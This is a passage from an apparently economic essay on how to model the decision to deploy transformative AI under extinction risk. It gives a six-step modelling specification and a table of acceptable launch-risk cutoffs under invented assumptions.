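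Weitzman objected to a similar argument about climate disasters, that when probabilities are small and imprecise, "they should be set precisely to 0". A model used to decide whether to deploy AI sets the risk of extinction to 0 if it leaves extinction out. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01 percent can enter that figure, which would barely change the result in most of the models above.

This reply has limits. People can imagine endless catastrophes, and Weitzman wondered whether his principle would freeze all progress if people took it literally. A model that omits extinction risk also omits benefits, including the chance that AI prevents a pandemic or another disaster that would otherwise end humanity. Omitting the risk usually does no harm for some questions, such as how to choose between two funds or how AI will change wages if people survive.

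Where extinction does matter, a modeller can report the risk cutoff instead of guessing the probability of extinction. Readers can then compare the cutoff with their own estimates, and a sceptic only has to argue that the true risk is below the cutoff.

### A specification to follow

A model of whether to deploy transformative AI could follow these steps:

1. State the decision and the alternative to it, including what would happen to growth and medicine without AI.
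2. Set death at zero, and choose the utility constant so that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption for the average American. Report results for γ of 1, 2 and 3.
3. List complete scenarios, each with its own consumption, lifespan and dangers, and assign probabilities to the scenarios as wholes.
4. Separate risks that come once, every year and with each advance. Calculate welfare for each possible hazard before averaging.
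5. Give loss of control and outcomes worse than death their own entries.
6. Report the risk cutoff first, and only then compare it with survey estimates.

The table applies these steps to an invented baseline in which γ is 2 and pure time preference is 2 percent. A successful launch raises consumption tenfold and has a 20 percent chance of raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Each later row changes one assumption.

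| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of failure at launch |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% |
| Log utility | 41% |
| γ = 3 | 25% |
| No chance of longer life | 13% |
| No pure time preference | 89% |
| 10% chance of the longer life without AI | 21% |
| Half of failures leave people alive on half of today's consumption | 42% |
| One failure in ten brings 1,400 years as bad as success is good | 25% |
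| Success leaves a known extinction hazard of 1% a year | 8% |
| Success leaves an even chance of a 0% or 2% yearly hazard | 13% |
| Extinction entered as 1% of today's consumption | 2% |

A launch risk of 5 percent would be acceptable in every row except the last, which depends on a coding choice that no evidence supports. A risk of 15 percent would be too high in four of the eleven rows. All these figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show whether waiting would be better.
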